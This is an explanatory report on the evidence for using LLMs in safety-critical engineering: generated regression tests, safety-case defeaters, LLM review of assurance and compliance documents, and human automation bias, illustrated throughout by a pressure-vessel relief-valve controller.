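Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured the effect on 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) from three large open-source Python projects. They planted small faults in the changed code and kept those that the project's own tests missed but another generated test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then generated tests from the faulty code, without access to the correct version, and had up to six attempts to make each test pass.

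The researchers ran each test on both versions. For the comparison, they also kept failing tests that an ordinary generator would discard.

| What the test did | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the fault: passed on faulty code, failed on correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Revealed the fault: failed on faulty code, passed on correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passed on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
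| Failed on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that confirmed the fault were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The generated test passed only if the call raised that error, and it would fail once a developer fixed the check.

These percentages apply only to code that already contains a fault. They do not mean that one in six generated tests in a typical project is harmful, because a test of correct code has no fault to confirm. The planted faults were also simple changes to operators or values, and Charoosaei and colleagues tested no model larger than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model.

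The table also shows that the usual filter would discard every test that revealed a fault, because each one had failed on the code given to the generator. By the study's counts, those tests made up 11% to 14% of all the failures, and the rest were bad tests. The share would be lower in code with fewer faults. There are too many false alarms for an engineer to inspect every failure in a large program, but doing so is probably worthwhile for the function that opens a relief valve.

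When the researchers carried the faults and the harmful tests forward through as many as 49 later pull requests, 83% to 91% of the tests still confirmed their fault at the end. Developers' own tests eventually caught the fault in 36% of cases for SciPy, but only 8% for pandas and 6% for Qiskit. A team that accepts such tests without checking them cannot count on later work to expose them.

### Errors shared by the requirement, the code and the test

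Generating tests from the requirement does not help if the model misreads the requirement both times. The 8.0 bar requirement could be misread because engineers measure pressure either as absolute pressure, relative to a vacuum, or as gauge pressure, relative to the surrounding air. The gauge figure is about 1 bar lower. Suppose the vessel's designer meant 8.0 bar absolute, but the requirement says only "8.0 bar".

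An LLM generates code that opens the valve above 8.0 bar gauge, or roughly 9.0 bar absolute. It then generates a test from the same sentence in the requirement, interpreted the same way. The valve opens at 8.3 bar gauge, and the test passes. Both the code and the test match the wording of the requirement, but the valve opens at a pressure about 1 bar too high. To find the error, somebody has to consult another source, such as the vessel's data sheet or its designer.

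*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a second check adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. If two checks each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but if they have the same blind spots, they miss nearly 20%. The argument is about AI review of AI-written code, but it applies equally to tests. The paper offers a hypothesis about how strongly the errors of related models overlap, but does not measure the overlap.

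Other work offers some evidence that LLM-generated programs can share a mistake even when their failures look independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared many generated solutions to the same programming problems. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but manual inspection traced most of them to the same mistaken approach. Eleven of the 34 came from a single model.

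*TDD-Agent* (2026) examined AI agents that write code and tests together and revise both after each run. In most of the failed attempts, the final code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's hidden tests. This could happen because the agent misunderstood the requirements or because its tests left out some of the required behaviour, and these two problems need different remedies.

In a study of a stronger model, the only problem found with the tests was that they were incomplete. For *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small software services from precise specifications, five times each. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests, so the researchers saw no case where the code and its tests misread the specification in the same way. They then planted 46 faults to see how many the tests would catch.

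The builder's tests detected 85% of the faults on average, while tests from the same model in a fresh session detected 95%. In the fresh session, the model wrote some tests from the specification before it received the code and added more afterwards. Most of the difference came from subtle interactions that the builder had programmed correctly but never tested. For example, a key that prevents double payment had to stay valid when the user logged in again, and the builder's tests never detected a fault in that rule.

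The fresh session did better on 11 of the 46 faults and the builder's tests did better on one, with no difference on the rest. On one of the three services, the two approaches did equally well. GPT-5.5, used as a verifier from another company, detected only 85% of the faults. Sion and April tried only one pair of models, so they cannot tell whether GPT-5.5 was weaker at the task or whether a different supplier adds little.

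The independent tests, written in a fresh session, also blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases when the team used them to decide on release. Much of this happened because the researchers' test software could not run some valid tests and counted them as failures. After this was corrected, the tests still blocked eight correct programs.

The fresh session also helped find gaps in the specification. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in one service. When the Claude verifier worked from the specification before seeing any code, it raised two of them in most runs, while the builder raised none. A similar question about the controller, "Is 8.0 bar gauge or absolute?", could be more useful than another passing test, though someone who knows the vessel would still have to answer it.

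### Tests from requirements in the automotive industry

Much of the research above used small programs or open-source libraries. A car or an aircraft has hundreds of requirements that affect one another. *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (2026) points out that existing LLM methods usually process requirements one at a time, so they cannot generate tests of how features interact.

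The controller could easily have one requirement to open the valve above 8.0 bar and another to keep it locked shut during maintenance. Each can pass its own test, but neither test covers pressure rising above 8.0 bar during maintenance, when the two requirements conflict. PTC's test assistant works from a single requirement, so the engineer has to think of testing the two together.

The automotive method first groups related requirements and summarises each group. The LLM then generates tests for individual requirements, using the group's summary as context, followed by tests for the group as a whole. These tests may expose the conflict if both valve requirements are in the same group.

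Industry studies often measure something other than how many faults the tests find. In *Automating a Complete Software Test Process Using LLMs* (February 2025), a study from Chalmers University and Volvo Group, Wang, Yu and colleagues automated the testing of more than 100 in-vehicle software interfaces. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), a survey of 26 studies, highlights a system called UMTG. Across two automotive case studies, 95% of the formal conditions it generated were correct. That is a good result for translating requirements into a testable form, but it does not measure what share of product faults the resulting tests would find.

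Ratings have the same limitation, because raters can fail to notice that a test is missing. *Automatic High-Level Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (2025) compared human-written test cases with ones generated by models including GPT-4o and Gemini. The test cases were short descriptions of what to test, without detailed steps. Raters scored the human-written ones highest, above 4 out of 5 on every criterion, and gave the generated ones satisfactory scores. A satisfactory draft may save an engineer from starting from scratch.

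### Gains measured as faults found

The best evidence in favour of generated tests comes from *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), which used real bugs from the history of Python projects and gave the LLM relevant material retrieved for each task. The generated tests detected four times as many faults as general-purpose human tests, with almost equal coverage. A team choosing by coverage would have seen little reason to prefer the generated tests. Because the human tests were general-purpose, the result does not show that an LLM beats an engineer who is looking for a particular fault.

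Generated tests can also improve when the model receives information about planted faults that its tests missed. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a tool that gives the model this feedback and has it try again. The tests reached mutation scores (the share of planted faults detected) of about 89% on two collections of small Java tasks, higher than both a plain LLM and EvoSuite, an established test generator that does not use an LLM. These scores measure only the detection of faults planted in code that the researchers treated as correct.

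*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a tool that Meta ran on WhatsApp, Instagram and five other platforms in late 2024. ACH starts with a description of a concern, in this case an earlier privacy fault. Llama 3.1 70B plants a similar fault in a section of code and checks whether the change affects behaviour. It then generates a test that must pass on the original code and fail on the altered version. ACH keeps only tests that catch a fault every existing test misses.

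From 10,795 sections of code, Meta's ACH tool produced 4,660 usable planted faults and 571 tests. Meta would have discarded 277 of those tests, almost half, if it had kept only the ones that increased line coverage. These tests ran already covered lines with new data, so they improved fault detection without increasing coverage. Engineers who reviewed tests for WhatsApp and Messenger accepted 73% of them and judged 36% relevant to privacy. In an earlier trial, engineers said that even some tests unrelated to privacy were useful because they covered corner cases.

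The tests gave Meta's engineers new protection against future faults, and the engineers still reviewed each test before it entered the product. The tests can't reveal faults already in the code, because the model is prompted to treat the original code as correct and the tool rejects any test that fails on it. If a team ran ACH on the smaller vessel's controller, later changes to the 8.5 bar limit, including the change to 8.0, would make the new tests fail.

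## AI in safety arguments, compliance checks and document review

Ten passing runs of test T-31 show that the relief valve opened in time on a rig. To convince a certifying authority that the vessel is safe in the factory, the engineers also have to explain why those runs matter and address what could still go wrong. They do this in an assurance argument, usually called a safety case when it concerns safety. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

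A tool that drafts or checks such a document could save a great deal of work. But people cannot test an argument by running it, as they can with a program, so it is harder to tell whether the tool did the job properly.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance argument starts with a claim, a statement that is either true or false. Engineers break it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence, such as a test result or an analysis. In the narrow sense, "argument" means the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims.

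| Part | Example from the pressure controller |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The controller keeps the vessel from bursting |
| Argument | The vessel is safe if the controller detects a dangerous pressure and the valve then opens in time, so the team must show both |
| Smaller claim | The valve opens within 200 milliseconds of the pressure reaching 10 bar |
| Evidence | Ten runs of T-31, the slowest taking 170 milliseconds |
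| Defeater | Unless the valve sticks after months without opening |

Engineers often draw this argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of shapes for claims, reasoning and evidence. The reasoning is usually the weak point. Here the 170-millisecond figure is not in dispute, but ten runs with a new valve may be poor evidence of how a valve performs after three years in steam.

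A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, such as a service record in which the same model of valve took 260 milliseconds. Others are reasons that correct evidence may not support the claim. If the team ran T-31 at 20 °C but the boiler room reaches 60 °C, the test result is correct but may be irrelevant. In a method called eliminative argumentation, engineers write defeaters into the safety case, remove the ones they can with further evidence and list the rest as remaining risks.

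Engineers don't always keep good records of defeaters, the doubts raised about a safety argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to propose a standard card for each one. The card records who raised the doubt (a person or a program), which version of the system it concerns, why it matters and how the team resolved it. Rejected doubts are kept too, because a later reviewer may need to know why the team dismissed them.

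### The NASA review of LLM-generated arguments

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025), both at NASA's Langley Research Center, looked for evidence that LLMs are fit for these uses. They found 14 works, including four preprints, two theses and a position paper. Seven proposed generating arguments or parts of them, six proposed generating defeaters, and four proposed translating arguments into formal logic; some proposed more than one use. Only eight of the 14 described a test of whether the idea worked.

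Four studies quizzed LLMs. One group asked 13 questions about the notation and six that asked for a small piece of argument, such as a goal with two sub-goals. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in online manuals. They also think such a quiz confuses the diagram with the argument. An LLM can place two sub-goals under "The vessel is safe" in correct notation even if neither mentions the pressure sensor.

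Six works tested whether an LLM produced something similar to an argument or a list of defeaters that people had written. *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, by Odu, Belle and Wang, for example, applies LLM generation to a self-driving system. Graydon and Lehman see several problems with this kind of test. The human examples came from papers older than the models' training cut-off, so a model may have reproduced text from its training data. The examples were also small and academic, and nobody had established that they were good ones to copy. They leave out much that is required by the standards used in aircraft certification, such as ARP4754B for the development of aircraft systems and DO-178C for software.

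Other studies compared models or prompt styles. These comparisons help a developer choose between tools, but they usually score each tool against the same kind of human-written example. If one model reproduces 50% of the known defeaters and another 60%, the second is better at this task. A certifying authority still doesn't know how many hazards a full safety case written with either model would miss.

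Graydon and Lehman therefore conclude that the studies have not demonstrated efficacy and that such tools remain "experimental". They also doubt the expected savings because, in their view, thinking is the hard part of a safety case, and a tool that saves typing may tempt people to cut the thinking short. Engineers who used to write the argument would now supervise a program, and only experiments on people can show how well they do this different task. A fair comparison would also include a printed checklist of common defeater patterns, which might help engineers as much as an LLM if LLMs are useful because they have learned those patterns.

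Their slides give an example of the kind of error they worry about. A Google search on safety cases for PES, presumably programmable electronic systems, returned an AI overview about personal protective equipment. The overview gave a reasonable definition of claims and evidence, then discussed masks and gloves.

The review dates from May 2025, so it could not cover the models that engineers use now. A lack of evidence doesn't show that the tools fail. But using a newer model would not fix the problem with these tests, because even a perfect score on a small published example would not show whether the model works on a 500-page safety case.

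### Finding defeaters with an LLM

*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) is the best-known test of whether a language model can reproduce known defeaters. It predates the NASA review, and Graydon and Lehman use it as an example of the method they criticise. Gohar and Lutz gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from two safety cases and asked for every defeater it could find. One safety case covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and had 61 claims and 103 known defeaters. The other covered the battery of a small drone, and had six claims and 20 defeaters.

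Two researchers judged whether the model's answers matched the known defeaters. In both cases, more than half matched completely and more than a third matched partly. Seventeen of the 123 (about 14%) had no match. GPT-3.5 also generated five reasonable defeaters for the drone that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might use extra power avoiding something in the air, such as birds, which do sometimes attack drones.

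Many of the misses concerned unstated assumptions, so counting them understates their importance. One claim about the collider depended on monitoring a 10 MHz signal. The analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might give a false indication that the beam was safe. GPT-3.5 did not raise this question. The equivalent question for the pressure controller is whether 10 bar is still the right limit. A model could list a dozen ways for the valve to open late without questioning that limit.

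CoDefeater addresses part of the NASA objection. Gohar and Lutz's team had recently written the drone argument, so GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have copied its defeaters from training data. But the argument had only six claims, and the model did not have to assess a whole safety case or decide whether the evidence was sufficient. Gohar and Lutz also mention redundant and far-fetched output, such as defeaters about budgets, but do not say how common it was. Their result therefore roughly measures recall on known defeaters and does not measure precision.

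In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger's team (2025) used an LLM to generate 171 defeaters for the collider and for an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. About 52% gave reviewers concrete information about what was wrong, where and why. Only about 5% contained errors beyond repair. In a separate trial, eight practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their own safety cases. People alone identified about 23% of the defeaters and the LLM alone about 30%, which supports using both.

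Viger also makes a good argument for this use over others. A fact that an LLM invents in a safety argument can create false confidence, whereas an invented defeater creates false doubt, and an engineer loses some time checking it. This argument applies to each defeater separately, though. The list as a whole can still create false confidence, because a team that works through 40 generated doubts may feel that it has searched thoroughly and stop before asking about the pressure limit.

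It is also unclear who can say which defeaters are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined the ratings that two experts had given to Viger's defeaters. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the cruise control system, the experts' ratings of the explanation matched for 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Given how often each expert used each rating, chance would produce about 57% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about −0.02. Across both systems and all parts of the defeaters, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44.

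Kappa tends to be low when almost everything gets a good rating, as happened here, so the experts disagreed somewhat less than the figure suggests. Even so, CoDefeater's two judges reached 0.81 when they only had to match answers to an existing list. Judging whether a new defeater is good is evidently harder. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the rating and report an average F1 of 0.84, but they trained it only on defeaters that both experts had rated alike, so it cannot settle the cases where the experts disagreed.

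### Whether people do any better

Human-written safety cases also fail. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, starts from that fact, asks whether AI would do any better, and distinguishes between useful and wasteful struggle. An engineer comes to understand a valve by working out why it might stick, but not by spending a day renumbering cross-references. A tool that removed only the wasteful work would be a clear gain.

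However, both kinds of work go into the same document. The UK's nuclear safety principles treat a safety case partly as a way for its owner to show that it understands the hazards. If the owner's engineers generate the document with AI and correct the wording, it may look the same but show much less understanding. Bloomfield mentions preferring a "worse" safety report for similar reasons.

Bloomfield also had ChatGPT and Gemini Pro extract claims from a project report and look for defeaters, then compared their lists. Both models raised similar central risks, including missing or incorrect trace links. Gemini also listed weaknesses in the safety argument itself. Neither model produced the defeater he considered key, although they did find the general class it belonged to.

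The overlap between two lists can give a rough estimate of how many defeaters exist, using a method that biologists use to count fish:

estimated total = (first list × second list) / number on both lists

If two models each list 20 doubts about the controller and ten are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10, or 40. Bloomfield estimated about 70 defeaters in all from his own lists, but he calls the calculation speculative. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but models with similar training data will tend to find the same defeaters, which makes the estimate too low. If the two lists of 20 shared 16 doubts instead of ten, the estimate would fall to 25, and the team would think its search almost complete.

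Bloomfield's point weakens any argument that compares LLMs with an ideal engineer, but it doesn't answer Graydon and Lehman, who accept that people make mistakes and ask whether people and the tool together make fewer than people alone. Bloomfield wants evaluations to measure understanding as well as efficiency. He expects that engineers will have to justify using AI for now, but may one day have to justify not using it.

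### A tool vendor's answer

Parasoft sells software testing tools, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. In *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development*, its chief product officer, Kirilenko (2025), agrees that a qualified person must build and sign the final argument. He proposes limiting the LLM to summarising and formatting test results and code-analysis findings that conventional software has already sorted, with a link from each statement to the raw evidence.

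Linking a claim to its evidence works well against invented evidence, because a reviewer can open the log of T-31 and check the 170 milliseconds. But the link shows only that the log exists and contains that number, not that a test at 20 °C supports a claim about a boiler room at 60 °C. Graydon and Lehman likewise insist that evidence is not an artifact, meaning that a file becomes evidence only through the reasoning that connects it to a claim. A link also cannot help a reviewer find a hazard that nobody wrote down.

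Kirilenko concedes that if AI saves ten hours of sorting but adds ten hours of oversight, the team should reconsider using it. He still calls the time benefits "very real", without giving any measurements. As an illustration, he describes an LLM condensing a 50,000-line analysis report into ten defect patterns in 45 seconds, but he doesn't explain how a reviewer would notice a pattern the LLM missed.

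### LLMs as reviewers of safety cases

Yu and colleagues instead had LLMs review safety cases written by people. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since superseded. Each model reviewed four published assurance cases against four criteria from the GSN standard, ranging from whether every claim has support to whether the whole argument is convincing. They used three styles of prompt and ran each prompt five times, which produced 960 reviews.

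The models also scored each case from 1 (no change needed) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average scores were fairly close, from 2.5 to 3.75, but their scores for the same case seldom matched. Agreement was slightly worse than chance in nine of 12 comparisons. A manager who saw only the averages could wrongly conclude that the four models agreed on each case.

Yu and colleagues could not calculate precision or recall because there was no public list of the true faults. Instead, one of them rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, after agreeing guidelines with another. The plainest prompts produced vague advice. With step-by-step instructions and a worked example, DeepSeek-R1 did best, and its reviews were highly informative but only moderately useful on most criteria. The ratings come from people who designed the method, so they are better for comparing prompts than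 for deciding whether to trust a review.

One safety case was for a pump that delivers painkillers to a patient, where too much or too little can do harm. The published argument gave no support for its claim that the design prevented overdosing. DeepSeek-R1 found this gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash also found it, but wrongly reported that the claim about underdosing had no support. The two claims shared the label G3, which probably caused the error.

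All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims, even where the authors had marked them as unfinished. They regularly found at least half of the duplicated labels but did not always find the rest. This is a poor result, since a short conventional program could find every duplicate. The models also criticised the cases for relying on documents that the models had not been given. An engineer with those documents could quickly dismiss such criticisms but would still have to read them.

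### Missed violations and false alarms

The pump example contains both ways in which a check against a standard can go wrong. Reporting that a supported claim has no support is a false alarm. Failing to report an unsupported one is a missed violation. An engineer can estimate their combined cost with a simple formula:

cost = missed violations × cost of each + false alarms × cost of each

In the earlier example of two reviewers, the second found four more defects than the first but raised eight more false alarms. If an engineer needs half an hour to dismiss each false alarm, the extra ones take four hours. The second reviewer is the better choice if a missed defect adds more than one hour of work on average.

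Missing a defect in a safety document nearly always does more harm than raising a false alarm. If the certifying authority finds the defect, the team may have to repeat tests and reissue documents. If nobody finds it, the equipment may fail; a pressure vessel, for example, may burst. A missed defect is also harder to discover. An engineer can identify false alarms by checking the items the AI flagged against the document, but checking only those items will not reveal a defect the AI missed.

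False alarms still matter, because too many of them can lead readers to ignore real warnings. A tool that flagged every sentence would catch every fault but be useless. Buyers therefore need the rates of both false alarms and missed faults, preferably reported separately for minor faults of form and serious faults of content. An overall accuracy figure can hide the difference between the two rates. If a document satisfies 190 of 200 rules, a tool that approves everything is 95% accurate but misses all 10 violations.

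This is why an LLM is a poor sole reviewer. If an engineer reads the whole document after the LLM, the engineer can still catch problems it missed and also benefit from its correct warnings. Without that second reading, every problem the LLM misses goes into the product, including the unnecessary and incorrect requirements that the models tested by Shefa and colleagues almost always missed.

### Compliance checks against regulations

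Checking a document against a regulation is harder than checking its notation, because someone has to interpret the rule. Nuclear power is one of the industries trying AI for this work. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan et al., 2025) examines AI for interpreting the rules that govern a plant's operation and for drafting requests to amend its licence. *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (National Reactor Innovation Center, 2026) describes a case study in which a generative AI tool drafted a chapter of a nuclear safety analysis, using engineering data it retrieved from a single authoritative source. The center considers the tool's integration with that source a success.

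Retrieval of that kind helps prevent the common error of copying an outdated value from an old document. If the controller's current limit is 9 bar in the database, an old value of 10 is less likely to appear in the draft. Retrieval doesn't ensure that the chapter covers every hazard. To check that, engineers would have to compare the draft with a hazard list written without the tool and count the missing hazards.

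Another approach translates claims and rules into formal logic, so that a conventional program can check them the same way every time. The weak point is then the translation, which Bloomfield tested on 285 claims from real safety cases. Gemini Pro reduced each claim to a subject, a verb and an object, then turned the result back into English for comparison with the original.

| Result after translation and back | Claims | Share |
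|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Small differences, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning altered or lost | 36 | 13% |

A common fault was dropping qualifications. One claim, for example, lost the words "internal and external" from "internal and external non-nominal conditions". For the controller, this would be like shortening "The valve opens within 200 milliseconds at temperatures up to 60 °C" to "The valve opens within 200 milliseconds". A program could then correctly mark the shortened claim as satisfied by a test at 20 °C, even though that test doesn't show that the original claim holds at 60 °C.

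Translating back into English exposes many such losses, but not all. Some entries in the safety cases were phrases without a verb, such as "Threat assessment by system architecture", so the model had to supply one. If it added "is adequate" where the engineers meant "is performed", the English version would also contain "is adequate", and the original has no verb to check it against. Bloomfield recommends that people look at incomplete and complex sentences before translation. His 13% error rate was measured with one model and a simple logical format, so newer models or richer formats may well do better, but compliance tools need measured error rates of this kind.

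### Generated trace links

A compliance check depends on trace links to find the right evidence for each requirement, and LLMs can generate these links too. Viger describes a closely related use, in which an LLM finds the parts of a safety case that a change affects. A large case may have thousands of connected parts, and a small product change can affect distant ones. Because the LLM works from the meaning of the text, the team does not need to maintain every link by hand.

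Early results are positive only for tightly limited changes, such as replacing every instance of one argument pattern or correcting typographical errors. Viger identifies two risks, recommending irrelevant parts and omitting critical ones, which correspond to false alarms and missed violations. For example, when a pressure limit drops from 10 bar to 9, an unnecessary link to the paint specification wastes a minute, while a missing link to the operating manual leaves the night shift with the wrong limit.

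Generated links can be no better than the requirements behind them. Suppose a requirement reads only, "The system shall respond promptly to excessive pressure." An LLM could link it to T-31, to a test of the warning light and to a test of the message to the control room, and each link would be defensible. The traceability matrix would then show a well-tested requirement, although nobody has decided what "promptly" means or which response the owner needs. A person filling in the matrix by hand might have stopped to ask what the requirement meant.

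A precisely worded but outdated requirement can mislead in the same way, because a tool will correctly link a 10 bar requirement to a 10 bar test even if the 10 bar figure is out of date. Engineers should therefore review requirements before generating links from them, and recheck a requirement's links when it changes. If a tool links a requirement to many loosely related tests, they should treat that as a sign that its wording needs work.

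## Experiments on people working with an AI assistant

An AI's good output does not always improve the work of the person using it. Suppose an LLM finds 14 of the 20 defects in the controller's specification, while an engineer working alone finds 12. If the engineer reads the LLM's list and then searches the specification as carefully as before, they should find about 60% of the remaining six defects, for a total of 17 or 18, provided the engineer and the LLM tend to miss different defects. If the engineer only checks the list, the total cannot exceed 14. An engineer who also wrongly dismisses three of the listed defects ends up with 11, one fewer than without the LLM.

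Tests of LLMs reviewing alone, such as those on safety cases, don't measure how well a team would do with an LLM. To find that out, researchers have to give people the tool and measure what they produce with it.

### How a crossover experiment works

The simplest experiment gives the AI to half the participants and compares the two halves. With only about 30 people, though, a few unusually good inspectors in one half can create a difference that has nothing to do with the AI. In a crossover experiment, everyone does the task twice, once with the AI and once without, and half of them start with it. These are invented scores for two groups:

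| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50, without AI | 52, with AI |
| Group 2 | 42, with AI | 60, without AI |

Scores average 47 with the AI and 55 without it, so the AI lowers scores by 8 points. Each average combines a first session and a second session, so the benefit of practice cancels out. Scores average 46 in the first session and 56 in the second, a gain of 10 points from practice. A team that tested only group 1 would have seen scores rise from 50 without the AI to 52 with it, and might have credited the AI with the improvement.

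### Students inspecting requirements with ChatGPT

Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, used a crossover design to study requirements inspection, the close reading of a specification for faults. In May 2025, 34 computer engineering undergraduates at the University of Florence inspected specifications for two video games a week apart, first Arkanoid (40 requirements) and then Snake (39 requirements). Half the students used ChatGPT for Arkanoid and the other half used it for Snake, with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 depending on their subscriptions and quotas. The researchers balanced the groups by how students rated their own skill at inspection and at using LLMs.

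The students looked for "requirements smells", which are signs that a requirement may cause trouble. The nine types included subjective words such as "user-friendly", optional phrases such as "if possible", unclear pronouns and contradictory numbers. A smell is not always a defect, so the students also judged whether each one was harmful. For example, the rule that the snake must not hit the edge of the board counted as a smell because it contains a negative, but the smell was harmless. Three of the researchers agreed on the correct answers, identifying 21 smells in the first document and 19 in the second.

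Using ChatGPT made no clear difference to how long the students took, and their F1 for finding smells was about 8% lower with it. The 95% credible intervals (ranges that have a 95% probability of containing the true value, according to the statistical model) overlap for the two conditions, so the true effect could be smaller or absent. The result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than for harm. We also can't tell from F1 whether the students with ChatGPT missed more smells or raised more false alarms.

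ChatGPT had almost no effect on how well students separated harmful smells from harmless ones. But the researchers scored this only for smells a student had correctly found, so this result does not make up for the ones the student missed.

### Whether starting with AI slowed learning

Broccia and colleagues estimate that F1 improved in the second session by about 12% for students who began without ChatGPT and by about 7% for those who began with it. The paper's summary box gives 6% for the second figure and describes the learning effect as halved, but with 7% the reduction is closer to two-fifths. These figures are estimates from a statistical model that holds other factors constant, not the raw changes in students' scores.

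Everyone inspected Arkanoid first and Snake second, so some of the improvement may have come from an easier document. That would not by itself explain the gap between the groups, but the gap has another problem. Suppose group 2 in the invented table had scored 56 in its second session instead of 60. There are at least two explanations that fit all four scores exactly:

- AI costs 8 points and practice adds 10, but starting with AI removes 4 points of that practice effect.
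- AI costs 6 points and practice adds 8, and group 2 was 2 points weaker from the start.

A crossover with two groups and two sessions cannot distinguish these explanations without further assumptions. Balancing the groups on self-rated skill makes a difference in ability less likely, but self-ratings are rough, and the researchers did not measure general ability or motivation. Slower learning is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that needs a different test, preferably one in which both groups finish with a session without AI.

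### What the experiment can and cannot show about engineers

Broccia and colleagues suggest, as "one plausible explanation" for the lower scores, that the students may have left part of the inspection to ChatGPT and engaged less with the requirements. They link this to automation bias. They collected the students' answers, and the students reported their own times and how many requirements they had used ChatGPT for. To measure automation bias, they would also have had to compare each wrong answer with ChatGPT's advice on the same requirement. The scores may also have been lower because ChatGPT defined an unclear pronoun differently from the students' handout, or because switching between the chat and the answer sheet distracted the students.

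The participants had little practice at inspection, and the result could be different with experienced engineers. They have a method for reading a specification and may quickly spot a bad suggestion, or they may be too busy to look closely. Broccia and colleagues call for repeating the experiment with professionals.

The documents were also simpler than industrial ones. Each requirement had at most one smell, and the students had a fixed list of nine types to look for. Most of the types concern wording, and the students could find even the contradictions from the document alone. They did not have to find requirements that were clearly worded but incorrect, such as a limit of 10 bar that should have been 9. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about such errors, which matter most in a pressure vessel's specification.

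### Experiments that measured automation bias

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured automation bias in cadets from the US Military Academy and members of the public, who did an identification task with advice from an AI system. The analysis used only easy cases in which the AI gave wrong advice, since people would probably have got most of these right without it. After adjusting for differences such as experience with AI, the predicted rate of following the wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Neither group consisted of engineers, but the study shows that rates can differ widely between groups given the same task.

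The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. In engineering tools, correcting a suggestion also often takes more work than accepting it. For example, an engineer can accept a suggested trace link with a click, but correcting it may mean opening two documents and finding the right test.

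*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found evidence of the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on work in their own field, and among the nine, the evidence was much weaker in studies that did the same. These studies tested decision aids rather than drafting tools, but they are a good reason not to apply a rate measured in online workers directly to safety engineers.

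Professionals can let a tool direct their attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs, sometimes starting from a review written by an LLM. They considered most of the LLM's points valid and concentrated on the places it had flagged instead of searching the rest of the code. They found more minor problems than reviewers without the AI review, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Similarly, an engineer might update the five documents on a list and never look for a sixth. Rejecting bad advice would not have solved this problem, because most of the LLM's points were correct.

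The LLM in that experiment is now old, and a current one might flag more of the serious problems. The reviewers' tendency to stay near the flagged places could then do less harm, but they would still depend on what the model had found.

### Better results for writing user stories and tests

People have done better with AI when the task was to produce something. In *A Large Language Model as a Support Tool for User Story Creation*, presented in July 2026, Garcia, Figueiredo and colleagues described a crossover experiment with 28 undergraduates from two Brazilian universities. The students wrote user stories and use cases for a technical support platform and for an app that sells organic food. With ChatGPT-4o, the average time fell from 12 minutes to 6. Two software engineering professors scored the work 0, 5 or 10, and the average rose from 7.0 without ChatGPT to 8.8 with it.

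The paper's abstract nevertheless reports "major quality problems" in the AI-assisted work, mainly that it was generic. Both statements can be true, because a generic story could still meet all the exercise's stated requirements and earn a 10. The professors' scores agreed only weakly (kappa = 0.295), so the 1.8-point gain is less certain than the time saved.

Twelve of the students mentioned overdependence as a drawback of using the LLM. Some described accepting an answer without reading it or checking any other source. These comments suggest over-reliance, but the experiment did not measure how many errors students accepted.

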